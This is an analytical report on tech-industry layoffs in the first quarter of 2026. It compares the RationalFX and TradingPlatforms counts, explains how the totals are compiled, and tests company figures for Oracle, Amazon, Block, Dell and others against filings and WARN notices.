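# Where the tech layoffs of the first quarter of 2026 fell, by country, sector and company

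## What was counted, and who counted it?

Technology companies have been cutting staff in large numbers since 2022, when many began to undo their pandemic hiring. The worldwide totals in the press come from private trackers and websites that draw on company announcements, news reports and legal filings. RationalFX, a British website about foreign exchange, compiled one widely repeated total for the first quarter of 2026, 78,557 layoffs between 1 January and 1 April. It assigned 59,510 of them to the United States. A second website, TradingPlatforms, published a very similar list of 80,117 layoffs, sorted by branch of the industry. About 28,000 of those were at cloud and software companies and about 19,000 at e-commerce companies.

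RationalFX assigns all of a company's cuts to the country where the company has its headquarters, wherever the cuts happen. About a third of the total is a single estimate for Oracle, the database and cloud company.

### The two publishers

IT Edge News (2026), an African technology site, republished the RationalFX release, which contains a ranking of companies, a breakdown by country and a projection for the full year. RationalFX lets anyone reuse the data and graphics if they credit it with a link.

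Journalists disagree about what kind of business RationalFX is. LeadDev's *Amazon alone is responsible for 52% of tech layoffs in 2026* (2026) calls it a "foreign exchange comparison site", ITWeb (2026) calls it a forex trading firm, and Network World, quoted in Slashdot's *Global Tech-Sector Layoffs Surpass 244,000 In 2025*, calls it a "U.K.-based financial services company". A British payments firm with nearly the same name, Rational Foreign Exchange Limited, became insolvent in November 2023, according to *Rational Foreign Exchange Limited enters special administration* (2023), a notice from the UK financial regulator, the FCA. The administrators' contact address, given in an FX News Group article of the same title, used the name "rationalfx". These sources do not establish who runs the RationalFX website in 2026.

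HR Dive (2026), a trade publication for personnel managers, calls TradingPlatforms a "U.K. broker connection firm". Neither publisher of these counts is a labour-statistics body. For a site that deals in brokers or currencies, a report on layoffs is mainly a way to get its name and a link into the news. The numbers may still be right, but readers can't assume they have the fixed definitions and scheduled revisions of an official series.

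Nikkei Asia reported the RationalFX figures in April, under a headline that credits RationalFX and is reproduced in Ben's Bites' *RationalFX* (2026). Articles that cite Nikkei for the total of 78,557 layoffs are therefore relying on the same list as those that cite RationalFX. Nikkei added its own reporting, including an interview with Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT services company Cognizant. RationalFX had attributed 37,638 of the layoffs to artificial intelligence, but Hodjat was not sure that they resulted from actual productivity gains. He told Nikkei that AI sometimes "becomes the scapegoat from a financial perspective", a remark also quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Tech industry lays off nearly 80,000 employees in the first quarter* (2026).

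RationalFX put the American share at roughly 76.7%, and Nikkei and many others repeated that figure, but 59,510 of 78,557 layoffs is 75.8%. The difference is about 740 layoffs, which doesn't change the overall picture, but the error suggests that few of those who repeated the percentage had checked it.

IT Edge News (2026) also ran the TradingPlatforms release. The Indian news agency IANS summarised the company's findings on 17 April in IANS's *Global tech layoffs hit 80,000 in Q1* (2026), and a long version appeared a day later as Oman Observer's *AI layoffs in the tech industry surge past 39,000 in 2026* (2026). Side by side, the two counts look like this:

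| | RationalFX count | TradingPlatforms count |
|---|---|---|
| Total layoffs | 78,557 | 80,117 |
| Assigned to the United States | 59,510 | 61,650 |
| US companies on the list | 54 | 62 |
| Oracle | 25,254 | 25,254 |
| Amazon | 16,000 | about 16,000 |
| Linked to AI | 37,638 | 38,088 |
| Cloud and SaaS (software rented over the internet) | none in the release | 28,390 |
| E-commerce and marketplaces | none in the release | 18,769 |
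| Projection for all of 2026 | 318,592 | 301,471 |

The RationalFX and TradingPlatforms totals differ by 1,560, or 2%. Several of their country figures are identical, including those for Australia (4,450), Sweden (1,938) and the Netherlands (1,700). But without the American figures, the TradingPlatforms total is 580 lower than the RationalFX total, so TradingPlatforms did not simply add to the RationalFX list.

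In the last row of the table, the larger count leads to the smaller projection, probably because the two counts cover different periods. RationalFX's projection of 318,592 equals its 78,557 layoffs divided by 90 days and multiplied by 365. The same calculation gives exactly the TradingPlatforms figure of 301,471 if its 80,117 layoffs fell over 97 days, which would run to 7 April. TradingPlatforms described its total as covering the first three months of the year, but it probably includes the first week of April as well. That extra week may account for some of the gap between the lists.

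Neither list confirms the other, because both companies used the same kinds of source and have exactly the same figure for Oracle. If that figure is wrong, both totals are wrong by the same amount.

### How the press merged the lists

RationalFX and TradingPlatforms both published figures by country, and the press carried both sets. The figures of 28,000 layoffs in cloud and software and 19,000 in e-commerce come from TradingPlatforms, as IANS noted when it reported them, so setting them beside RationalFX's total of 78,557 mixes two lists. The RationalFX release contains no totals by sector, and neither do the accounts of the Nikkei article by Tom's Hardware, TweakTown and TechSpot (2026).

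Rounding made the two lists easy to confuse, because the first total became "nearly 80,000" and the second was given as "80,000". TechRadar's *Nearly 80,000 tech workers have already lost their jobs in 2026* (2026) credits Nikkei with a figure of "78,000 to 80,000", a range with one list's total at each end. A reader who has seen coverage of both lists can easily conclude that 28,000 of the 78,557 layoffs were in cloud and software, which nobody has shown.

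Mixing the two lists makes little difference here. The 28,390 cloud and SaaS layoffs are 35.4% of the TradingPlatforms total and would be 36.1% of the RationalFX total. The order of the sectors would hardly change either, because Oracle and Amazon account for so many of the layoffs in the top two. But the lists have different closing dates, so any percentage should use the total from its own list.

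### How the tallies are made

RationalFX explained its method in a February edition of the report, published as African Eye Report's *Tech Layoffs 2026* (2026). Its staff gather reports of layoffs from TrueUp, a tech job portal; the news site TechCrunch; Layoffs.fyi, a public tracker built from press reports and company announcements; and databases of WARN notices. A WARN notice is the advance warning of a mass layoff or plant closing that US law requires larger employers to file for particular sites. The staff then add up the cuts for each company, sort the companies by country of headquarters, and rank both the companies and the countries.

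TradingPlatforms works in much the same way. It takes data from several layoff-tracking websites and checks state WARN filings, according to a later release, *Enterprise tech layoffs hit 13,000 in 2026 as ServiceNow cuts deep* (IT Edge News, 2026). Its sector table puts each company in one category, so all of Amazon's 16,000 cuts count as e-commerce, even though TradingPlatforms links them partly to Amazon's cloud business.

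Most of this data is second-hand. The new tallies draw partly on TrueUp and Layoffs.fyi, which are themselves compilations, and the same round of cuts can appear in a tracker, a news story and a WARN database. To avoid double counting, the compiler has to recognise these as one event. In February, for example, RationalFX listed the payments company Block with about 1,100 cuts, roughly 10% of its staff. By the April release the figure was 4,000, which TradingPlatforms also used and described as nearly 40% of the workforce. RationalFX seems to have replaced the old number with the new one rather than adding them, which would have given 5,100.

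The compilers add up *announced layoffs*, which are job cuts that a company has made public or that someone has reported, whether or not the workers have left. This count can be far from other measures. Suppose a software company in Ohio has 10,000 employees on 1 January. In February it announces 1,000 layoffs worldwide, to be completed by the end of 2027, and files a WARN notice for 250 of them at its main office. By 31 March, 300 of the 1,000 have left. Another 200 people have resigned, and the company has hired 400 and bought a competitor with 300 staff.

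A tally like the RationalFX count would show 1,000 layoffs for this company in the first quarter, all in the United States. WARN notices alone would show 250. The *net headcount change*, the difference between staff numbers on the two dates, is a gain of 200, since the company now employs 10,200 people. These figures are all correct, but each measures something different.

The same doubt can arise over a real company. Quinn (2026), in *Tech Layoffs Jump 40% in Q1’26 as AI Fever Spikes*, reports that the computer maker Dell had cut 11,000 employees so far in the year. That many layoffs would have put Dell third in the RationalFX ranking, ahead of Block, yet it is not in the top ten. This may be because the 11,000 is a net change in headcount, which would include people who resigned and were not replaced.

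Each total needs a date because the compilers keep adding to their lists. RationalFX counted 30,700 layoffs in its February report and 45,363 by 11 March, when Network World published *Tech layoffs surpass 45,000 in early 2026* (2026). Three weeks later its count was 78,557, and Oracle's figure alone equals about three quarters of the increase since 11 March. The TradingPlatforms count had reached 84,223 by 18 April, when the Oman Observer printed both that total and the old one, 80,117, in the same article. By August the TradingPlatforms count was 163,427, according to IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026).

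### What the method leaves out or blurs

Some companies announce layoffs only as a percentage of staff. TradingPlatforms describes the cuts at the crypto exchange Gemini as roughly 30% of its staff and those at Crypto.com as about 12%. Converting these to a number of jobs requires a staff figure, which may be out of date. This affects the quarter's total far less than the estimate for Oracle does. TradingPlatforms lists 4,499 layoffs at nine blockchain and crypto companies, with about 4,000 at Block and some 500 at the other eight combined.

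Contractors are mostly missing from the counts. A company's layoff announcement usually covers only its own employees. When the company ends an agreement with a staffing agency, the agency's workers lose their placements, but the company doesn't announce a layoff. Unreported cuts are also missing, and are probably more common at small firms and in countries with less press coverage. RationalFX conceded in February that reporting from China is often limited and hard to verify. Its April release lists 150 layoffs for the whole country, a figure better read as a sign of poor information than as a measure of Chinese job losses.

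The count also includes layoffs that had not yet happened. It lists 1,900 cuts at the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson, but about 1,600 of those were proposed cuts on which the company had begun formal consultations with the Swedish unions. The TradingPlatforms total of 84,223 included around 1,000 layoffs that Disney was only expected to make. A plan that takes two or three years to carry out is counted in full in the quarter it is announced, so a count for January to March can include people who will still be in their jobs the following year.

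Disney also raises the question of where the tech industry ends. RationalFX counted layoffs at the electric-scooter maker Ola Electric and the home-design platform Livspace. Both publishers count everyone laid off by a company on their lists, including recruiters and accountants at Amazon, but not programmers laid off by banks.

Because so much is left to the compiler, totals for the same three months vary widely. Layoffs.fyi counted 70,474 layoffs, according to TechRadar. The monthly figures in Voronoi's *Tech Sector Has Cut 100,000 Jobs in 2026; Bigger Wave Still Coming* (2026) add up to 98,623, about a quarter more than RationalFX found. Voronoi's figure for Oracle is 30,254, which is 5,000 more than in the other two lists, but this explains only a quarter of the gap with RationalFX. The rest must come from differences in which other companies each compiler included and which numbers it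 accepted for them.

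## Which companies made the most cuts?

Oracle and Amazon together made 41,254 of the 78,557 layoffs in RationalFX's count, or 52.5%. The ten largest entries account for 58,154, or 74%. The percentages in the table are calculated from the release in IT Edge News.

| Company | Headquarters | Layoffs | Share of total | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | United States | 25,254 | 32.1% | 32.1% |
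| Amazon | United States | 16,000 | 20.4% | 52.5% |
| Block | United States | 4,000 | 5.1% | 57.6% |
| Meta | United States | 2,200 | 2.8% | 60.4% |
| WiseTech Global | Australia | 2,000 | 2.5% | 63.0% |
| ams OSRAM | Austria | 2,000 | 2.5% | 65.5% |
| Ericsson | Sweden | 1,900 | 2.4% | 67.9% |
| ASML | Netherlands | 1,700 | 2.2% | 70.1% |
| Atlassian | Australia | 1,600 | 2.0% | 72.1% |
| CoverMyMeds | United States | 1,500 | 1.9% | 74.0% |

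The numbers drop sharply after Amazon. Block, in third place, cut a quarter as many jobs as Amazon, and the eight companies from Block down to CoverMyMeds cut 16,900 in total, only slightly more than Amazon alone. Five of the top ten companies are American. The other 49 American companies in the count laid off 10,556 people, an average of about 215 each.

A few companies account for so much of the total that one announcement can change the shares substantially. In the February edition, which African Eye Report published, Amazon's 16,000 layoffs made up just over half of the 30,700 total. By April, Amazon's number was the same, but its share had fallen to a fifth, mainly because Oracle had joined the list. Oracle's figure is an estimate; without it, the total falls to 53,303 and Amazon's share rises to 30%. Meta would have ranked third if RationalFX had closed its list a few weeks later. It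 announced cuts of about 8,000 jobs on 23 April, according to NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (2026).

### Amazon, Block and Atlassian

Amazon's figure is the most reliable in the ranking because it comes from the company itself. In a message that Amazon (2026) published on 28 January, Beth Galetti, a senior vice-president, told employees that the cuts would affect about 16,000 roles. ABC News' *Amazon to reduce workforce by 16,000, company says in email to staff* (2026) reported that Amazon had already laid off 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025. Galetti said that some teams had finished reorganising then, while others had needed until January. According to Dabo (2026), the January cuts affected corporate staff worldwide, in units including cloud computing, retail, human resources and media.

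Galetti's stated aims were to reduce layers, increase ownership and remove bureaucracy, and her message doesn't mention AI. NerdWallet still listed Amazon among companies that had explicitly named AI investment as the main reason for their cuts. RationalFX seems to have been more careful, since its AI-linked total without Oracle's 25,254 cuts is 12,384, too few to include all of Amazon's 16,000.

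Even Amazon's figure counts roles, not people who left. Most of the US employees in those roles had 90 days to look for another job at the company, and Galetti wrote that Amazon would keep hiring in areas it considered strategic. Ninety days from 28 January is 28 April, so many of them were probably still on the payroll when the quarter closed, and some may never have left.

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, reached third place in two steps. On 7 February, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that up to 10% of staff could lose their jobs during annual performance reviews. RationalFX's first figure for Block, about 1,100, matches the top of that range. On 26 February, the company announced a far larger cut. Block's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice that US-listed companies must file after major events, puts it at more than 40% of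 the workforce. Kurtenbach (2026) reported that the company was cutting more than 4,000 of its more than 10,000 staff.

RationalFX's 4,000 is therefore a rounded minimum. It may also leave out people who had already left through the performance reviews, because Block measured the 40% against its workforce on 26 February. Nobody has published how many people that was.

Block clearly went ahead with the cut. It had expected to spend $450 million to $500 million on it, mainly on notice periods, severance, benefits and share awards, and to be substantially finished by the end of June. Payments Dive (2026) reported that restructuring cost the company about $495 million in the first quarter. That is roughly $124,000 for each of the 4,000 jobs.

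Jack Dorsey, Block's chief executive, attributed the cuts to AI, telling shareholders that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company". Sceptics suspected that Block was instead correcting for having hired too many people. Amrita Ahuja, the finance chief, answered them in an interview with Fortune (2026) by pointing to gross profit per employee. It was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed there while the staff grew to around 13,000. It then rose to roughly $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets.

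Ahuja's figures show that Block was becoming more productive per head before February, but not whether AI was the cause. Cutting 40% of the staff raises gross profit per employee by two thirds even if gross profit stays flat, so most of the jump to $2 million would follow from the cut. Part of the earlier rise came from having fewer people, since Block had already shrunk from about 13,000 employees to a little over 10,000. A company that had hired too many people would show the same pattern once it began to let them go.

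Atlassian's chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, announced about 1,600 layoffs on 11 March, roughly 10% of the workforce. The Sydney company, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, planned to largely finish them by 30 June at a cost of $225 million to $236 million, and to put some of the savings into AI and sales to large businesses, according to CRN's *Atlassian Plans 1,600 Layoffs With Savings Shift To AI, Enterprise Sales* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Atlassian cuts 10% of workforce as company restructures around AI* (2026) reported that more than 900 of the jobs were in software research and development.

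Cannon-Brookes told staff that "our approach is not 'AI replaces people'", but added that AI did change the skills the company needed and the number of roles in some areas. Five months earlier, he had predicted that Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years, according to The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* (2026). Atlassian's share price had fallen by more than half since January, in a general sell-off of software companies. Bloomberg's *Atlassian to Reduce 1,600 Jobs in the Latest AI-Linked Cuts* (2026) mentioned both AI and a slowdown in the industry since the pandemic. RationalFX tied all 1,600 layoffs to AI, a stronger claim than Cannon-Brookes made.

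### WiseTech, ams OSRAM, Ericsson and ASML

Most of the 7,600 layoffs listed for these four companies were still only planned at the end of March. They make up just under 10% of the worldwide count, so including them early makes little difference to that total. It makes much more difference to the count outside the United States, because they are two fifths of the 19,047 layoffs that RationalFX assigned there.

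WiseTech Global, which makes logistics software in Sydney, announced its cuts on 25 February with its half-year results. In *WTC reaffirms FY26 guidance & accelerates AI transformation* (2026), the company said it expected to lose approximately 2,000 roles during the financial year to June 2026 and into the following one. Hedgman, in *WiseTech Global to cut 2000 jobs as AI overhaul reshapes workforce*, put this at about 29% of the staff, across 40 countries. Product development and customer service were to shrink by up to half, and other departments could follow from July.

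Zubin Appoo, the chief executive, said that "the era of manually writing code as the core act of engineering is over". But the company also wanted higher profit margins and was still absorbing e2open, an American software company it had bought in August 2025. The cuts covered e2open's teams too, so some may have resulted as much from the merger as from AI.

By 30 June WiseTech had cut about 1,200 roles under the programme, according to its full-year results, *WTC record revenue, up 79%, exceeds guidance EBITDA, up 54%* (WiseTech Global, 2026). Three months after the quarter ended, the company had made only about 60% of the cuts that RationalFX counted for that quarter. The other 800 may still come, since the original plan ran into the following year, but 2,000 is much too high a figure for the cuts made between January and March.

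On 10 February, ams OSRAM, an Austrian-German maker of lighting and optical sensors, launched a programme called "Simplify", intended to save €200 million a year by the 2028 financial year (ams OSRAM, 2026). The company said the programme would affect around 2,000 employees, roughly half of them in Europe. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, lists the expected end date as 31 December 2029 in its database of large restructurings (Eurofound, *Osram, Internal restructuring in World*, 2026).

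The company is moving production of some established semiconductor products from Regensburg in Germany to Asia, and the market for halogen lamps is shrinking. Eurofound says the programme includes closing the lamp factory at Schwabmünchen by 2027, with the loss of 270 jobs. Its database had already listed that closure in 2025. If those 270 jobs are part of the 2,000, more than an eighth of the figure was not new in 2026. In May ams OSRAM (2026) reported the first savings from the programme.

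On 15 January, Ericsson announced a proposal to cut about 1,600 jobs in Sweden, which account for most of the 1,900 layoffs in its entry. Ericsson (2026) said in the same announcement that it would not announce its other efficiency measures separately. The figure for the remaining 300 must therefore come from another source, which the RationalFX release doesn't identify.

Ericsson said it wanted to reduce its costs while protecting its investment in technology. The Star's *Ericsson plans to shed 1,600 jobs in Sweden* (2026), a Reuters report, links the cuts to slow spending on 5G networks and to US import tariffs. The planned cuts would affect more than one in ten of Ericsson's roughly 12,600 employees in Sweden. Its worldwide staff had already fallen by around 5,000 over the previous year, according to Eurofound's *Ericsson, Internal restructuring in World* (2026).

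Eurofound's two entries for Ericsson's Swedish cuts give different dates for the job losses. The worldwide entry dates them from the day of the announcement to the end of 2026, while the entry for Sweden, Eurofound (2026), dates them from 31 December 2026 to 30 June 2027. The later dates seem more realistic, because in January Ericsson had not yet decided which sites or roles to cut and hoped to finish the union talks within the year. On that timetable, none of the 1,600 employees lost their jobs in the first quarter.

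ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, announced 1,700 job cuts on 28 January, the same day it reported record results. It had made a net profit of €9.6 billion in 2025, according to DutchNews (2026), and employed 43,520 people, so the cuts amounted to about 4% of its staff. ASML (2026) told employees that engineers had complained of slow processes. It proposed to assign most engineers to a specific product instead of moving them between projects, which would make some roles unnecessary, mainly in leadership. It also planned to streamline its IT department.

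The message doesn't mention AI, but TradingPlatforms wrote in the release carried by IT Edge News that ASML had made the cuts to free resources for "AI-driven chip equipment development". That may be a reasonable guess, since ASML's customers make AI chips, but ASML didn't give that reason.

ASML's figure of 1,700 job cuts is also net. The company planned to create new engineering jobs at the same time and move some people into them, so more than 1,700 existing roles could disappear. It also planned to keep hiring in manufacturing, customer support and sales, and its total workforce could still grow. Eurofound (2026) expected 1,500 of the losses to be in the Netherlands and the process to last until the end of 2026.

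### Meta and CoverMyMeds

The sources explain only some of Meta's 2,200 layoffs. In February, RationalFX listed 1,500 at Meta, about 10% of Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality headsets. According to African Eye Report, Meta made these cuts because it was shifting money from the metaverse, its project for shared virtual worlds, to areas including AI after years of heavy losses on the metaverse.

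By April, RationalFX had added another 700 layoffs to Meta's total, but its release gave no date or business unit for them. TradingPlatforms linked 900 of Meta's layoffs to AI, according to the Oman Observer, but that number matches neither the Reality Labs cut nor the later addition. The 1,500 layoffs at Reality Labs are therefore reasonably well described, while the rest of Meta's total depends on the compilers' counts.

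The figure for CoverMyMeds, an American company whose software helps doctors and pharmacies get insurers' approval for prescriptions, is the least well supported in the top ten. The release lists 1,500 layoffs without a date, department or reason. TradingPlatforms counted 1,641 layoffs at three health-technology companies, which could include the same 1,500, but the two lists are not independent. If the true figure were several hundred lower, CoverMyMeds would drop out of the top ten, though the worldwide total would hardly change.

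### Does Dell belong on the list?

RationalFX's top ten leaves out the 11,000 job cuts reported at Dell. NerdWallet's list dates them to 16 March, and Telangana Today's *Oracle, Amazon, Dell lead global job cuts amid AI push* (2026) ranks Dell third for the first quarter, behind Oracle and Amazon. Adding Dell's cuts to the RationalFX count would raise the worldwide total to 89,557 and reduce Oracle and Amazon's combined share from 52.5% to 46%.

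The 11,000 figure comes from comparing two of Dell's annual reports. Dell Technologies' *Form 10-K* (2026) lists approximately 97,000 employees on 30 January 2026. CRN's *Dell Has Reduced Its Workforce By 27 Percent* (2026) notes that the company had reported about 108,000 a year earlier. Trackers put the cuts in March because the new report came out on 16 March.

Dell's financial year began on 1 February 2025, and only its last month, January 2026, falls within the quarter. If the staff had shrunk at an even pace, about 900 of the 11,000 jobs lost that year would have gone in that month. Telangana Today dates Dell's headcount of 108,000 to January 2024, which is a year too early, since by CRN's figures Dell still had about 120,000 employees then.

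Layoffs account for only part of the 11,000 drop in Dell's headcount. Dell attributed the decline to reorganisations, limits on outside hiring and other cost measures, so part of it probably came from leaving vacancies unfilled. Dell also sold Secureworks, a cybersecurity subsidiary, on 3 February 2025, three days into the financial year. Any Secureworks staff in the earlier figure would have dropped out of the later one without losing their jobs. Dell did not publish a breakdown separating layoffs from other reductions, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *More tech layoffs* (2026).

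Dell recorded $569 million in severance costs for the year, mostly for selling, general and administrative departments, according to Fox Business' *Dell workforce shrinks by 10% for third consecutive year* (2026). That would pay for about 4,600 layoffs at Block's cost of about $124,000 per job, or about 9,200 at half that cost. The higher estimate may be closer, because Block's charges included share awards and Dell probably has more staff in countries with lower pay. Either way, Dell laid off thousands of people, most of them probably in 2025.

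In its release, RationalFX doesn't explain why Dell is missing, but the omission fits a count of layoffs announced since 1 January, because Dell's annual report disclosed a fall in staff that had already happened and did not announce a new round of cuts. The count may include smaller Dell layoffs below the top ten, for instance from WARN notices. RationalFX isn't entirely consistent, since it lists ASML's 1,700, which is also a net figure, but ASML was announcing a specific plan, while Dell was reporting the result of a year of hiring and departures.

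There is still a case for including Dell, as some trackers do. A company that cuts a few jobs at a time, without a public announcement, can shrink as much as one that announces a single large round. Dell's staff fell from 133,000 to 97,000 in three years. That loss of 36,000 exceeds RationalFX's figure for Oracle, and a list of announced layoffs can miss much of a decline like that.

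## How many jobs did Oracle cut?

Oracle gave no total for the layoffs it made in March 2026, so every published figure is an estimate. RationalFX's figure of 25,254 is probably the midpoint of a bank's estimated range plus a small batch of cuts from 2025. Oracle's annual report, published in June, shows that its staff shrank by 21,000 in a year. That drop is consistent with 25,254 layoffs, but also with several thousand fewer.

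### The emails of 31 March

At about 6 a.m. local time on 31 March, employees in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and other countries received an email from "Oracle Leadership". It said that Oracle had eliminated their roles and that this was their last working day, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is cutting up to 30,000 employees* (2026). They immediately lost access to company systems. Neither their managers nor HR had warned them.

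Bloomberg reported on 5 March, citing unnamed sources, that Oracle was planning to cut thousands of jobs, some of them in roles it expected AI to make unnecessary. On the day of the layoffs, CNBC also gave the number only as "thousands", citing two people familiar with the matter, according to RTÉ's *Oracle begins layoffs affecting thousands, CNBC reports* (2026). Oracle declined to comment to the trade publication CRN. CRN's *Oracle Layoffs Hit Sales, Engineering, Security* reports that engineers, managers and directors lost their jobs, in areas such as security, sales and the business-software division NetSuite.

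Employees posting on Reddit and Blind, an anonymous forum for professionals, said teams in two Oracle units were cut by at least 30%. Those posts are a poor guide to cuts across the company, since people in the worst-hit teams have the most reason to post.

The only exact numbers come from WARN notices. California EDD's *WARN Report for 7/1/25 to 6/30/26*, the state employment department's list, shows 702 Oracle layoffs at four sites, in notices dated 1 April. Oracle notified Washington state of another 491. Oracle (2026) also notified Missouri on 31 March of layoffs at its Kansas City campus. WARN Firehose's *Oracle Layoffs*, a page that collects WARN notices, lists 539 affected workers there.

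The WARN notices in those three states cover 1,732 layoffs, about 7% of RationalFX's figure of 25,254. That figure could still be right, since WARN notices cover only American sites and about two thirds of Oracle's staff work outside the United States.

Without a confirmed total, news reports used an earlier estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 job cuts from TD Cowen, an American investment bank. The Next Web described this as roughly 18% of Oracle's 162,000 employees, but that percentage fits only the top of the range; 20,000 would be about 12%.

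TD Cowen estimated that cutting 20,000 to 30,000 jobs would free $8 billion to $10 billion in cash, which Oracle needed for its data centres. That is roughly $333,000 to $400,000 per job, whereas Oracle's entire research and development budget in the year to May 2026 was about $220,000 per employee in that department. The estimate may cover more than one year of savings, or savings other than pay. It was an outside calculation of what Oracle might do, not a count of the people laid off.

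### Where 25,254 probably comes from

Despite its precision, the figure of 25,254 most likely comes from adding a separate notice of 254 layoffs to 25,000, the midpoint of TD Cowen's range. Neither RationalFX nor TradingPlatforms breaks the figure down in its release, and it matches no number that Oracle is known to have announced.

The Oracle figure in Voronoi's data, which comes from a tracker called SkillSyncer, supports the same conclusion. It is 30,254, which is the top of TD Cowen's range plus the same 254, and two unrelated estimates would rarely end in the same three digits.

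Oracle did give notice of 254 layoffs, but in 2025. California's EDD lists 187 in Redwood City, 36 in Pleasanton and 31 in Santa Clara, all notified on 2 September 2025 and effective on 3 November. Shanthi M (2025) reported the same three numbers that week in *Oracle Cuts Over 200 Jobs In California As Earnings Release Nears*.

Four months later, on 21 January 2026, Storyboard18's *Oracle to cut over 250 jobs in Bay Area* (2026) reported that Oracle was about to cut 187, 36 and 31 jobs at the same three sites, effective "in the coming weeks". People Matters' *Oracle plans to cut over 250 jobs in Bay Area* carried nearly the same story. California EDD has no Oracle notice between the middle of December and the end of March, so these articles almost certainly described the September notice, which covered jobs that had been gone since November.

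A compiler who trusted the January articles would have entered 254 layoffs for Oracle in early 2026. RationalFX's February ranking is consistent with this, since Oracle was not in the top ten, where the lowest entry was 677, according to IT Edge News' *Amazon accounts for over half of 2026's global tech layoffs* (2026). In April, according to the Oman Observer, TradingPlatforms described the 25,254 layoffs as the result of "multiple rounds since January", which would fit 254 in January and 25,000 in March.

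This reconstruction is an inference. RationalFX or TradingPlatforms could confirm or refute it by publishing the separate entries behind the figure. Voronoi assigns all 30,254 layoffs to March and none to January, which fits the reconstruction less well, but SkillSyncer may have merged the two entries under the later date.

If the inference is right, the 254 shouldn't be in a count for 2026, although removing it would barely change the total. The other 25,000 is a much larger problem, because it is a midpoint that TD Cowen didn't single out. Adding an exact number to a rough one made the total look more precise than either the bank or Oracle had been.

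LayoffCheck's *Oracle Layoffs* enters 30,000 for 31 March and correctly dates the 254 layoffs to September 2025. But it lists those 254 twice, once as a total and once site by site, and lists the same 289 layoffs from August 2025 three times. It also adds the 702 California layoffs to the 30,000, which presumably already includes them. Its total of 32,544 Oracle layoffs since 2022 is therefore too high even if the 30,000 is right.

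TradingPlatforms still put Oracle's layoffs at 25,254 in its analysis of 26 June, according to HR Dive, although Oracle had filed its annual report, a better source, four days earlier.

### What the annual report shows

Oracle's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), lists approximately 141,000 full-time employees on 31 May 2026, down from 162,000 a year earlier. The fall of 21,000, or 13%, is a net change in headcount, but some news outlets mistakenly reported it as the number of layoffs, including Tom's Hardware in *Oracle lays off 21,000 employees in just 12 months* (2026).

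As with Dell, the net change also depends on hiring and on departures for other reasons, and the 21,000 covers twelve months, not just March. Eurofound's *Oracle, Internal restructuring in World* (2025) records that Oracle announced more than 3,000 job cuts worldwide on 5 September 2025, including 404 in Romania. Those jobs were expected to end between 3 November and 3 January, within Oracle's financial year. The 254 job cuts in California, which took effect on 3 November, were probably part of the same round.

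The table shows what would have to be true for different numbers of layoffs in March. It assumes that exactly 3,000 people were laid off in the autumn round and that everyone laid off in March had left the headcount by 31 May.

| Layoffs in March | Layoffs including the autumn round | What else must have happened during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 18,000 | Other departures exceeded hiring by 3,000 |
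| 20,000 | 23,000 | Hiring exceeded other departures by 2,000 |
| 25,000 | 28,000 | Hiring exceeded other departures by 7,000 |
| 30,000 | 33,000 | Hiring exceeded other departures by 12,000 |

A company of Oracle's size loses thousands of people a year through resignations and retirements. If Oracle cut 25,000 jobs, it would have had to replace all of them and hire 7,000 more while cutting costs. That is possible, since Oracle was expanding its cloud business quickly, but it makes the upper half of TD Cowen's range look less likely than the lower half.

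Oracle's year-end headcount of 141,000 may, however, include people it had already laid off, which would favour a higher number of layoffs. The notices in California and Washington give 1 June as the date the jobs ended, one day after Oracle's financial year closed. The employees stopped working on 31 March but may have stayed on the payroll for the 60 days' notice that the law requires. If Oracle counted them, the year-end figure included at least 1,193 people who had already received the email. That number could be higher if Oracle used similar dates for workers in other states or countries. If the headcount included 5,000 such people, 25,000 layoffs in March would require only 2,000 more hires than departures.

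The cost of the layoffs doesn't settle how many jobs Oracle cut either. Oracle spent about $1.8 billion on restructuring in the year to May 2026, nearly five times the $374 million of the year before. The Next Web reported that Oracle had recorded $982 million of this in the first nine months, before the March emails. That leaves about $800 million for the last quarter, or $32,000 for each of 25,254 people. But companies often have to record severance costs once layoffs are probable, so some of the $982 million may also have been for the March layoffs. If all $1.8 billion was for those layoffs, the average would be about $71,000 per person.

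Both averages are well below Block's $124,000, but they are plausible for a company with so many employees in countries with lower pay. With 20,000 layoffs, the same spending would average about $40,000 to $90,000 per person, which is just as plausible. The accounts rule out a small round of cuts, but they are consistent with both 20,000 and 25,000.

The report shows that research and development fell from 50,000 employees to 43,000, a drop of 14%, and sales and marketing fell from 31,000 to 25,000, or 19%. Together the two departments account for 13,000 of the net loss of 21,000. The rest of the company, including services, cloud operations and administration, shrank by about 10%. The department figures are also net changes, so a transfer from one department to another would affect both.

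Oracle's spending on research and development nevertheless rose, from $9.9 billion to $10.3 billion. Most of the layoffs came two months before the end of the year, too late to reduce the annual wage bill by much, so the increase doesn't show that the company was paying its remaining developers more or replacing the others with software.

### How much of the total depends on Oracle

Oracle accounts for about a third of RationalFX's count, so the uncertainty in its entry is larger than most of the other entries. TD Cowen's range spans 10,000 jobs, more than Block, Meta and WiseTech cut combined. The next table shows RationalFX's results recalculated with different Oracle figures and everything else as published.

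| Oracle layoffs | World total | Oracle's share | Share linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle left out | 53,303 | none | 23% |
| 20,000 | 73,303 | 27% | 44% |
| 25,254 (as published) | 78,557 | 32% | 48% |
| 30,000 | 83,303 | 36% | 51% |

The uncertainty about Oracle alone could make the world total about 5,000 higher or lower. The general picture would still be a quarter with more than 70,000 announced layoffs, most of them at American companies, but the last three digits of 78,557 are meaningless, and the difference of 1,560 between the RationalFX and TradingPlatforms counts is much smaller than the uncertainty. Oracle's place at the top of the ranking is fairly safe, because even 20,000 layoffs would put it well ahead of Amazon's 16,000. It would lose first place only if the true figure were below TD Cowen's whole range, which the annual report doesn't rule out.

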